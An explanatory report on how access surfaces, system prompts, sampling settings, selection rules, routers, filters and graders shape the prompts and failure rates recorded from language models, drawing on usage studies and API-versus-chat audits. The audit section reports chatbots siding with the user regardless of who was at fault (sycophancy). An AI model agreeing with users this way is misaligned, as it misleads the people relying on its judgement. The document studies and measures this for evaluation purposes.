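# How deployment interfaces and sampling choices shape the prompts and responses observed from language models

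## What happens between a user's request and a recorded response

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Software around the model picks one piece and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the response is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. Businesses also connect models to their own software, so a person may use one in a bank's help window or a programmer's editor without knowing which model it is.

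Developers, regulators and researchers learn how a model behaves mostly from records of what people typed, what came back, and whether someone judged the response acceptable. These records depend on the model, but also on the app, the text the product added, the sampling settings, and the rule that decided which response the person got. Two companies could therefore offer the same model and collect quite different records. A developer could also find that an unchanged model fails more or less often in use than it did in testing before release.

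### One request, step by step

Suppose a tenant has moved out and her landlord has kept the deposit. She wants the money back, but no record will directly contain that aim.

A tenant opens a chat app on her phone. The app is her access surface, the route she uses to reach the model. Other people reach the same model through a coding tool or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and receive a response. The route affects what people write. On her phone, the tenant types "landlord wont return deposit what can i do". A housing charity whose software uses the API might send the whole tenancy agreement and a list of questions.

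The message the tenant types is her prompt. Some writers use "prompt" for everything the model receives, but that is better called the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (the word fragments in which a model handles text) included when someone samples from the model. The tenant's eight words are a small part of her context, which begins with a system prompt she does not see. In it, the company behind the app gives today's date and instructions about tone and topics that need care. Next comes a note, saved from an earlier chat, about where she lives. The app also runs a web search and adds the results.

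The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, sorted the messages in a conversation by source: OpenAI, the application developer, the user, a tool, or the model. When the user asks a second question, the model's first response becomes part of the context for its next one. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that the input at each turn contains all of the earlier conversation plus the new message.

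According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. A researcher who sends the tenant's exact sentence through the API is therefore testing the same model on a different input.

The model uses the context to compute probabilities for possible next tokens. Suppose a tenant needs to know her landlord's deadline, which is 14 days by law, and the model assigns a 90% probability to "14" and 10% to "30". The software then draws a response from these probabilities, using sampling settings such as temperature, so the tenant may get the right deadline on one draw and the wrong one on another.

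The app may draw more than one response. Each is a candidate response, and the procedure that picks the one to show, rate or keep is the selection rule. The rule may simply pick the first candidate, or it may use a filter that blocks some responses or a second program that scores the candidates and selects the best. The tenant sees one answer and can't tell what the others contained.

The company then stores a log of the exchange. A minimal log holds only the prompt and the displayed response, while a full one also holds the rest of the context, the model version, the settings, any tool results and the discarded candidates. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript" for the complete record of one attempt at a task, and distinguishes it from the outcome. In its example, a booking system's transcript ends with an announcement that the flight is booked, but the outcome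 is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

In the last step, a grader decides whether the response counts as a failure. The grader may be a person, code that looks for an exact answer, or another language model with written instructions. In the tenant's case, a response could fail if it states a wrong deadline. Under a stricter rule, it could also fail for leaving out the free dispute service. The choice of rule would change the recorded failure rate even though the tenant would receive the same answer.

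### The contexts in use and the contexts in the test

The deployment distribution, written P, is the mix of contexts that a model receives in real use, including the share about deposits, the share about code, and the share that come at the end of a long conversation. The evaluation distribution, written Q, is the mix that testers use to evaluate the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same two letters to analyze red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

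P is specific to a product and a time. A chat app and a coding tool have different Ps even if one model serves both. P also depends on the model, because later turns contain the model's earlier responses. Replacing the model therefore changes some of the contexts as well as the answers.

Analysts rarely see all of a deployed model's traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, business and API traffic, and conversations with attached files, so they describe their production estimates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

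Someone chooses Q, and testers often pick hard prompts on purpose. Using requests that have caused trouble before helps them find failures quickly, but they can't tell from the results how often an ordinary user would encounter a failure unless they can connect Q to P.

Such a connection requires at least overlap, meaning that every kind of context that matters in deployment must have a real chance of appearing in the evaluation. The two mixes of contexts can differ. For example, a test can contain far more deposit disputes than the app receives. But if it contains none, it cannot support a claim about deposit disputes without some further argument that they resemble something the tester did include.

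### The observed failure rate

With these terms, the observed failure rate in deployment is a sum over contexts:

observed rate = Σ P(x) × f(x)

Here x is a context, P(x) is its share of use, and f(x) is the probability that the displayed response to it fails under the grader's rule. For a test, Q(x) replaces P(x). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise extends the probability of a harmful output on one query to the risk over a distribution of queries.

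Whole contexts seldom repeat exactly, so in practice an analyst sorts them into kinds and uses the average failure rate within each. For example, a model might fail on 1% of ordinary requests and 10% of difficult ones.

If 90% of requests are ordinary, the observed rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

If the mix is half and half, the observed rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%.

The second figure is almost three times the first, although the model is the same. Over a million responses, the first mix would produce about 19,000 failures and the second about 55,000. Each figure is correct for its mix, so a company planning its complaints desk needs the figure for its own.

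Let P be the 90/10 mix and Q the half-and-half mix. Readers who know P can recover the 1.9% deployment rate if a tester publishes the 1% and 10% rates separately, but not if the tester publishes only the pooled 5.5%, since many different pairs of rates average to 5.5%. In general, this correction multiplies each test result by an importance weight, the ratio P/Q for its kind of context.

The correction fails without overlap. A test of ordinary requests alone would put the failure rate at 1%, and a larger test of the same kind would give the same figure with more confidence. In Kaur's extreme case, all of a model's failures lie in contexts that are vanishingly rare in Q but make up nearly all of P, so the test may find no failures while most users run into them. A clean result on Q therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate under P without an assumption that links the two.

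### Changing the rate with the prompts held fixed

The other factor in the sum, f(x), refers to the displayed response, so it depends on the sampling settings and the selection rule as well as the model's probabilities.

The sampling setting affects how often a failure appears in the log. In the tenant's case, the model assigns a 10% probability to the wrong deadline, "30". If the app switches to always taking the most probable continuation, she gets "14" every time and the failure disappears from the log, though the model still assigns 10% to "30". The same switch can make other failures more frequent. If the model assigns 60% to a wrong answer, the user gets that answer every time instead of about six times in ten.

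Selecting among responses can change the failure rate further. Suppose the app draws two candidates for each request and uses a perfect checker to show a good one whenever there is one. The user then sees a failure only if both candidates fail. If every ordinary request has a 1% chance of failure on each draw, every difficult one has a 10% chance, and the draws are independent, both candidates fail 0.01% of the time for an ordinary request and 1% of the time for a difficult one. A cautious tester might instead draw two responses and keep the worse, so that a request counts as a failure if either response fails.

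| Selection rule | 90% ordinary, 10% difficult | Half and half |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, shown as it is | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Two draws, better one shown | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| Two draws, worse one kept | 3.7% | 10.5% |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of nearly a hundred, and all six describe one model with one set of probabilities.

The table's figures depend heavily on the assumption that every difficult request has the same 10% chance of failing. An average of 10% could also arise if one difficult request in ten failed on every draw and the rest never failed. A second draw would then be useless, because whenever one candidate failed, the other would too. If ordinary requests behaved the same way, every row of the table would show 1.9% and 5.5%. Telling these cases apart requires a test with several responses per prompt. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical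 Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction, dividing the variation in test results into differences between questions and inconsistency on repeats of a single question.

When a model attempts a task repeatedly, the reported success rate also depends on what is counted. In an example from Anthropic, a system succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task. It has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. A developer could report either number. The first is more useful to a customer who needs the system to work every time, and the second to a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that runs.

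Kaur identifies a problem with a safety figure in the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The card reported failures on 4 of 328 harmful prompts, or 1.2%. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of responses that failed. Readers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate closest to what users experience.

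Graders add errors of their own. If the true failure rate is 1.9%, and a grader misses one failure in five and wrongly flags one good response in a hundred, the recorded rate will be about 2.5%. The recorded rate is higher because good responses far outnumber failures, so the grader wrongly flags more good responses than it misses failures. It is therefore important to check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample, including responses that passed.

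### What a measured rate can support in a safety claim

According to Kaur, the harm rate an evaluator observes depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting responses, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is expected to misuse the system, and how) and the sampling, so it is not a property of the model alone. A claim such as "the model fails 1.9% of the time" is incomplete without the configuration and the mix of inputs.

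Comparisons between models suffer most when that information is missing. Suppose a second model fails on 0.5% of ordinary requests and 8% of difficult ones, so it is safer than the first on both. If its users send the two kinds in equal numbers, its observed failure rate is 4.25%, compared with 1.9% for the first model under the 90/10 mix. A regulator who compared the two published rates would prefer the first model, even though it is less safe.

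The main remedy is to keep good records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluation bodies, recommends that testers keep full inputs and outputs and record the model version, the company serving the model, the settings, and whether safeguards were on. The company matters because two providers can run the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. The test should also reflect the conditions of actual use as far as is practical. A result from the bare API can still be informative about a chat app, but anyone relying on it should explain why the app's system prompt, search results and filters would not change it much.

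Some safety claims are about whether a model can produce a response, rather than how often it does. If a developer says that a model cannot produce working instructions for some dangerous act, one reproduced example is almost enough to refute the claim, however rare such requests are in P. A tester looking for that example has good reason to choose a Q quite unlike ordinary use. The share of attempts that succeed then reflects how the tester searched and does not measure the chance that a user will receive such a response.

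## How the interface shapes the prompts people write

A tester who wants prompts like those in deployment has to know what shapes them. They depend partly on the interface, which is the screen, form or program through which a person reaches the model. The interface affects P, the mix of contexts in real use, in two ways: it attracts some people and tasks more than others, and it changes how a given person words a given task. A programmer's coding tool would seldom receive the tenant's question about her deposit. A housing charity's web form would receive it, but with separate boxes for the date she moved out and the sum she is owed, her wording would differ from the eight words she typed on her phone.

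A tester who moves from one product to another can often use importance weights to correct for selection. Differences in wording are harder to correct, because the first product's log may contain no prompts worded like those people write in the second.

### Who comes to each access surface, and for what

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from OpenAI's logs, dating from May 2024 to mid-2025. It includes one message from each, so a forty-turn conversation counts the same as a single question. Software classified the messages, and the researchers read none of them.

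The sample covers the Free, Plus and Pro plans. It leaves out business and education customers, people who opted out of sharing messages for training, people who gave an age under 18, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Accounts that OpenAI banned for misuse presumably sent an unusually high share of harmful prompts, so a safety test with prompts chosen to match these figures would include too few harmful ones.

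Practical guidance, seeking information, and writing account for nearly 80% of use in this sample. In about two thirds of the writing messages, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they supplied, so the context contains a draft as well as a request. Only 4.2% of messages concern computer programming. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

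Coding makes up a larger share of work use on Claude than on ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues compare their finding that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages involve programming with an earlier estimate that 33% of work-related Claude conversations involve coding, and they attribute the gap partly to differences between the products' users. The percentages also have different bases, since the Claude estimate counts only conversations that may involve an occupational task, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Work accounted for 27% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 and a larger share a year earlier, so even if every programming message was for work, programming would make up at most about 16% of work messages, about half the Claude figure.

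A gap this large in the share of coding requests can double an observed failure rate. A model that fails on 5% of coding requests and 1% of everything else would fail on about 1.2% of all requests if 4.2% of them were for coding, and on about 2.3% if a third were.

The interfaces of a single company differ too. The June edition of the Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), a series of studies of how people use Claude, compared the coding tool Claude Code with a category that combines the ordinary chat app and Cowork, a product for longer tasks that the model can pursue on its own. Anthropic sampled conversations continuously for this edition, whereas it had used a single week for each earlier one. The choice of week can matter a good deal. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

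In chat and Cowork, the most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and technical work made up about a sixth. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported a 35% share for coding in the March edition. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that coding fell by half, because the June figure is based on what Claude produced, and a conversation about why a program crashes may be counted as an explanation.

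Anthropic also rated how much each conversation left to the model's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About a third of that difference came from selection, because people used Claude Code for a different mix of outputs. The rest came from people delegating more even when they wanted the same kind of output. Half of the chat and Cowork conversations that produced a blog post or article took 13 or more rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Short corrections that refer to earlier drafts are common in logs of these chat and Cowork conversations but almost absent from the Claude Code logs.

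The choice of model does not explain this gap. Claude Code sessions ran far more often on Opus, Anthropic's more capable model line, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations served by the smaller Sonnet. Differences between users might explain some of it, since users were not randomly assigned to Claude Code and those who choose it may be inclined to delegate more in any interface.

In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found that in just over half of Claude.ai conversations the user was learning, revising something with Claude or getting feedback, while automated use dominated the API. A business's program can send one template thousands of times with a different customer record in it each time, so its prompts have little in common with questions people type.

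People and tasks also move between interfaces. In its March edition, which drew on one week in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ten most common tasks had lost share on Claude.ai since November. The Decoder reported a fall from 24% to 19% and noted that coding was shifting to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing part of the traffic. When programmers leave the chat app for a coding tool, the distribution of prompts in the chat app changes even if nobody writes differently.

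### Public collections of conversations

Researchers outside these companies cannot sample the logs, so many rely on two public collections. Both contain real prompts, but each set came through an unusual interface.

For WildChat, researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024 to people who agreed to have their conversations collected. They hosted the chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The offer would have appealed most to people who knew the site, wanted to use a paid model for free, and did not mind strangers reading what they wrote. A person with a medical worry or a confidential contract had good reason to go elsewhere. WildChat is also used to forecast how new models will behave, and those forecasts are subject to the same selection bias.

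LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from 2023, collected from a demonstration site for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. A visitor may come to the Arena to compare models, and a riddle or trick question is more useful for that than a request to shorten an email, so some of the prompts are tests.

Neither collection records what the person was trying to achieve. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) cites this missing intent as one reason why results on real conversations are hard to compare with results on standard benchmarks. It also cites the different mix of questions and the lack of known correct answers.

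### Changing the interface and holding the task fixed

Prompts logged from different interfaces can differ because the interfaces attract different users and tasks, and because the interface itself affects how people word their prompts. An experiment can separate these two effects by giving the same people, or randomly assigned groups, the same task on different interfaces.

Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tested two interfaces that make short prompts harder to send. The first, which they introduced in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), has a button that the user must press and hold. The required time falls as the prompt gets longer, from 54 seconds at 15 words to zero at 150 words or more. The second replaces the wait with a slider that the user must move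 up and down, as many as 203 times for a 15-word prompt.

Twenty-nine people recruited online used an ordinary button and both new interfaces to request short stories about given nouns. The median prompt had 15 words with the ordinary button, 35 with press-and-hold and 49 with the slider. The stories requested through the new interfaces also resembled their prompts more closely.

The medians do not show that, with each new interface, 16 of the 29 participants sent exactly as many words as they had written when they first tried to submit. Some of them had already written a long prompt, and others accepted the penalty. Practice with the task could also explain part of the increase, because everyone used the ordinary button first. Joshi and Vogel chose this order because they feared that the other interfaces would influence later prompts.

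A second experiment, with 30 new participants, added suggestions. When a participant stopped typing for a second, a small box displayed a question suggesting a way to expand the prompt, such as how the characters' relationship influences the story. The table gives the median prompt length in words.

| | Ordinary button | Press and hold | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 15 | 35 | 49 |
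| Suggestions shown | 19 | 155 | 150.5 |

Suggestions made no significant difference to prompt length with the ordinary button, but they added more than 100 words when short prompts required a wait or a slider. Participants who faced a wait or a slider stayed on the page longer and saw a median of 22 or 23 suggestions, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary button. Their median prompt lengths were almost exactly 150 words, the length at which that requirement ended. Joshi and Vogel chose that threshold, and the typical prompt might well have been about 80 words long if they had chosen 80.

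The suggestions were questions that participants had to answer in their own words. Autocompletion supplies the words, so it could make different people's prompts more alike in a way these questions would not.

Restricting a chatbot's responses can also change the prompts people write. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short answers to essay questions with a conventional chatbot and six deliberately awkward ones, in a balanced order. People sent an average of 2.13 prompts per task with the conventional chatbot and 6.04 with one that replied in only one sentence. One participant who had asked whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs then asked separately for the advantages, the disadvantages and ways to overcome the disadvantages. People sent about three times as many prompts for the same task,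 and most of these were fragments that make sense only with the earlier turns.

Another of the six interfaces rejected prompts shorter than 20 words. One participant met the minimum by adding strings of repeated letters to an ordinary request, and another pasted in the model's earlier answers. A developer who looked only at word counts would conclude that people had started explaining themselves more fully.

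### A form for students' prompts

*Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface meant to improve the content of students' prompts in a graduate robotics course. Students chose whether they wanted to understand, implement or debug something, then filled in a short form. The software assembled their entries into one prompt. The researchers randomly assigned 26 volunteers to the form and 32 to ordinary ChatGPT for two lab sessions. In a third session, everyone used ordinary ChatGPT.

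The form seems to have discouraged some students from sending prompts. In the group given the form, 46% (about 12 of 26) sent three prompts or fewer, compared with 25% (8 of 32) of the other students. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. Brender and colleagues report no test of it, and the average number of prompts did not differ significantly between the groups.

In the second session, students with the form sent a higher share of clear prompts about developing code (p = 0.036). In the third session, without the form, the groups did not differ. This is weak evidence that the interface improved the prompts only while students were using it. For prompts about developing code alone, the researchers tested three qualities in each of the two sessions. If the form had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about a quarter of the time.

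In the logs from the course's second session, students typed an average of 71 characters per prompt and pasted in another 457. A tester who wrote one-line programming questions would miss most of what the model received.

### An interface that sorts prompts between models

Some interfaces change which model receives the prompt without changing its wording. Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, built a chatbot with energy-efficient, balanced and performance modes, each served by a different OpenAI model. It showed one estimate of energy use before the user sent a prompt and another with each reply. Eleven people from the researchers' own networks used it for five days and sent 278 prompts.

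Users sent 55.8% of their prompts in the energy-efficient mode, and their prompts did not get shorter. Ten of the eleven said they chose this mode when they did not need high accuracy. If their account is right, the large model received more demanding requests overall than the small one, although both served the same people in the same window. Comparing the two models' failure rates from such a log would be unfair to the large model.

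The study had no control group, so it cannot show how often participants would have chosen a small model without the energy estimates. Patkar and colleagues also asked participants about their energy awareness every day, and they acknowledge that participants may have guessed the study's aim and picked the low-energy mode more often as a result.

### The same question with and without a person in between

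The experiments so far show that prompts change, and *ChatBench* measures how much this affects test results. Chang and colleagues took 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. They put each question directly to two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, 50 times per model. They also gave the questions to people recruited online, who had to chat with one of the models before answering and earned ten cents for each correct answer. The sampling temperature was the same in both settings.

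When models could reply only with a letter, as in many benchmark rankings, their test accuracy differed from the accuracy of people working with them by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the models answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. In these free-answer tests, GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points. When people used the models, the gap between the two was 9 points if people could go straight to the chatbot and 5 if they first had to try the question themselves. A company choosing between a large model and a cheaper one could reasonably decide differently based on the results with users.

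Accuracy in the conversations depends on both what people type and what they do with the response, since they can reject a correct answer or spot a wrong one. To separate the two, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 direct attempts but that a person using it then got wrong. There were more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o. The model had given the right answer in 36% of them, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. So in most of these cases the person had no correct answer to reject, because the model had responded differently than it did in the direct attempts. In 69% of them the person's first substantive prompt was not a close copy of the question. Often it was a related question that left out something the model needed, such as a figure in a mathematics problem.

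The person's wording sometimes helped the model. On questions that a model almost never solved alone but that people using it got right, the model itself supplied the right answer in nearly half of the conversations.

Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the person passes on the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the person accepts the answer. Another model classified the conversations, so the exact share is uncertain. The participants had a complete, carefully edited question on their screens. The tenant has no such text to copy, so her first message may well omit more than theirs did.

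A benchmark can cover every topic that users ask about and still contain few of the contexts they create, so overlap in topics is weak evidence that the benchmark represents real use.

Chang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the missing contexts by training a model to play the user. They trained it on conversations covering 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Before training, the simulated user made too few human mistakes and overestimated how well people would do. After training, its accuracy on each question correlated with that of real people at 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8b. Asking the models the questions directly and letting them answer freely gave correlations of 0.49 and 0.61, so the simulated user added little for Llama-3.1-8b.

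### From a few dozen people to hundreds of millions

The experiments on prompt writing had between 11 and 58 participants, and most assigned them a task. They are good evidence that an interface can change prompts, but they don't show whether the change would last once people got used to the new design, or how large it would be in a product the size of ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users by July 2025.

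They are even less informative about rare prompts. If none of the 278 prompts in the energy study had been of some dangerous kind, the true share of such prompts could still be up to about 1% by the usual statistical rule, and the real uncertainty is greater because only 11 people wrote the prompts. Users of ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1% would be about 26 million a day.

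A developer could measure a new interface's effect on common prompts by giving it to a random portion of users and comparing their prompts with everyone else's. It would also have to count the users who left, because customers can switch to another app, while participants in an experiment usually tolerate an interface they dislike until the session ends. After the robotics course, 60% of the students who had used the form wanted only ordinary ChatGPT in future, and 12% wanted only the form. If a product introduced such a form and the users who disliked it left, the average prompt in its log could improve even if nobody had learned to write a better one.

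## What the product adds between the user and the model

After the tenant presses send, parts of the app called product layers surround her eight words with other text, may choose which model answers, and may change or withhold the answer. Some layers add to the context x, and others act on the response and change f(x), the chance that the answer she sees is a failure.

### Instructions, memory and search results

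A company can rewrite its system prompt overnight without changing the model, and the new prompt may affect answers to questions the company never considered. For example, an instruction to keep replies short on phones could remove any mention of the free dispute service from the answer the tenant receives, and that answer would fail under the stricter grading rule.

Memory supplies notes such as where the tenant lives, which is useful because deposit rules vary by location. Personalisation adds preferences that the user has set or the app has inferred. Saved information can also do harm. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a lawsuit over a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health answers to the user's religious identity and did not recommend immediate care. A tester with a new account could not check this claim,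 because the answers would have depended on information the app had stored about that user.

There is little evidence on how much memory changes answers in general. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between the questionnaire answers of 15 regular users of chat apps and those of their apps. The participants completed 11 psychological questionnaires, then had their usual app answer the same ones. The questionnaires cover 56 traits, so a few correlations would appear by chance in a group this small. The participants had also chosen their own apps, which could account for some of the correlations.

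Web search and other tools work in a loop. The model writes a request, the product carries it out, and the result becomes part of the context for the model's next step. The same prompt can therefore lead to a different context each time. Pu and colleagues sent 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.4 with web search on, three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API. Of all the distinct web pages cited by two answers to the same question, 17–18% appeared in both answers when they came through the same route, and 10.9% when one came through ChatGPT and the other through the API. Most of the variation was therefore present even when the route stayed the same. To repeat an exchange, a tester needs the prompt and either the saved search results or a simulated tool that returns similar ones.

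### Routing between models

Since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT has used a router, software that chooses which of several models answers a message. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026) report that the router moves particularly sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They found no indication that the router is active when someone calls the older GPT-4o through the API. A tester who sends a distressed user's messages to the API may therefore get answers from a model that ChatGPT would not have used.

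Suppose a fast model fails on 20% of sensitive messages and a reasoning model fails on 4%. If the router recognises three quarters of these messages and sends them to the reasoning model, users see a failure rate of 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%. Testing each model alone would give 20% and 4%, but a tester could not calculate the 8% without knowing how often the router misses a sensitive message.

A product may also switch a feature on or off depending on the question. ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT, uses models with health-specific training, according to OpenAI. Pu and colleagues manually selected it for all 50 of their questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight all concerned someone else's health, so a parent who asks about a sick child might get an answer from ordinary ChatGPT.

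### Filters, refusals and fallback

An input filter checks the prompt and can stop it before it reaches the model. An output filter checks the response and can withhold it. If either filter blocks something, the product may show a refusal or send the request to another model, known as a fallback. When a fallback answers, a log of displayed answers contains its response and doesn't show what the first model wrote or would have written.

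Filters also make mistakes. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1.9% of a million requests, and a filter catches 90% of these but also blocks 1% of the good answers. About 1,900 harmful answers still get through, and the filter blocks about 9,800 good ones. A grader who counts only harmful answers would record a failure rate of 0.19%, while one who also counts needless refusals would record about 1.2%.

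Anthropic sells one model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Testing only the more restricted product may miss things the model can do, while testing only the less restricted product may overstate how often users of the more restricted one receive dangerous answers.

The same difference can arise between two ways of accessing one company's model. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared how ChatGPT and Gemini handled sensitive statements on their websites and through their APIs, and found systematic differences in moderation. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, the study used 100 statements, and the websites were more restrictive. With GPT-4o as the judge, the websites moderated 18% of responses, compared with 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's. With a different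 classifier, the figures were 82% for the websites and 58% for the APIs.

The size of this gap depends heavily on the judge. For ChatGPT, the website moderated 1.4 times as many responses as the API when GPT-4o was the judge, and 15.6 times as many when Claude was. The direction is the same across judges, but no single ratio is reliable enough to use as a correction.

The gap also varies by topic. In GPT-4o's judgements of Gemini, Lantern reports a ratio of seven to one for statements about sexuality and no difference for hate speech, while the API was more restrictive for miscellaneous offensive topics. If the five categories were of equal size, each had 20 statements, and a ratio of seven to one could mean seven statements against one.

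### Formatting and style

The last layer renders the response on the screen, with headings, lists and links. The product can also affect style earlier, through the system prompt, so some of an answer's formatting comes from the model.

Pu and colleagues found clear differences in style between ChatGPT and API answers, but the differences depended on the model version. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT answers averaged 377 words, compared with 268 through the API, and had more headings and lists. About 37% of the ChatGPT answers contained an emoji, while under 1% of the API answers did. With GPT-5.4, the ChatGPT answers were still slightly longer, but they had fewer headings and lists and were harder to read.

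The two versions also differed in how often they invited the user to continue, for example by asking for more information. GPT-5.3 did so in 98% of its ChatGPT answers and 71% of its API answers. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 67% and 99%. A researcher who had measured only GPT-5.3 would have concluded that ChatGPT makes answers more engaging, which was not true of GPT-5.4.

The medical content differed much less. Pu and colleagues listed the clinical concepts, such as diagnoses and tests, that each GPT-5.3 answer added to the patient's question. These concepts overlapped by about 65% between two answers from the same surface and by about 62% between two from different surfaces. An API test could therefore be a fair guide to which conditions ChatGPT mentions but a poor one to whether a patient can follow the answer.

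### An audit of seven chatbots

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of these layers. They tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three Claude models, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They sent each prompt to both the web interface and the closest matching API model.

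The prompts came from nine benchmarks. Six test general abilities such as arithmetic and school science, and the researchers used a shortened set of 858 of their questions. Two more, with 200 questions each, cover social bias and factual knowledge. The ninth measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking. It uses 100 stories from a forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute, each in its original version and in one that reverses who was at fault. A model that sides with the writer in both versions is agreeing regardless of the facts. The score is the share of stories in which the model avoids this, so a higher score means less sycophancy.

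Wang and colleagues used new accounts and turned off memory, chat history and, where possible, tools. They could not turn off web search in Gemini, so its prompts on both surfaces included an instruction not to search. Their software submitted each question to all sessions within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to affect only one surface. They repeated every question five times between March and May 2026 and graded the answers from both surfaces the same way.

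The paper's main text describes a new chat for every question, but according to an appendix, the bias questions ran one after another with earlier ones in the history. Wang and colleagues repeated these questions in separate chats for two systems, and the scores hardly changed.

Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the interface, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems scored lower through the interface, with gaps ranging from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). Some scores on individual benchmarks were higher through the interface. For example, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9% on the bias questions in ChatGPT and 91.5% through the API.

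The largest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the sycophancy measure. The model sided with the writer in both versions of about 27% of the stories through the API and about 56% in the chat interface. Across the seven systems, the gap averaged about 12 points on this measure and about 2.4 on the other eight benchmarks. More than a third of the overall gap therefore comes from greater agreement with the user, which has little to do with how well the systems answer factual or reasoning questions.

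On WinoGrande, a test in which the model chooses which of two words fits a blank, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT. The standard error of this 19-point gap over the five trials was 4.9 points, which implies a spread of about 11 points between trials. Random variation in the answers of an unchanged system would produce a spread of only about 3 points. Something else probably differed from trial to trial, possibly the version of the model behind the chat window. Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between accounts, but they ran that check on the bias questions and did not include GPT 5.4 Thinking.

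The interface was also less consistent than the API. Two answers to the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time through the interface.

The choice of surface also affected rankings. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark by API score and by interface score, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean identical orders. It was 0.96 for factual knowledge, on which scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 for the academic test MMLU, on which every system scored between about 92% and 96%. Systems with such close scores could easily change places if the API tests were repeated, so the average probably exaggerates how much the interface reorders clearly different systems. But some larger leads also disappeared. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Haiku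 4.5 by 5.1 points on WinoGrande through the API but lost to it by 0.7 points in the chat interface.

Wang and colleagues compare moving from the API to the interface with downgrading to an earlier model version. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the gap between the API and the interface averaged 5.0 points. GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4, both tested through the API with reasoning off, differed by an average of 4.5 points in absolute value. The two gaps are similar in size, but "downgrading" is misleading because the newer version scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks.

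### Attempts to reproduce the interface through the API

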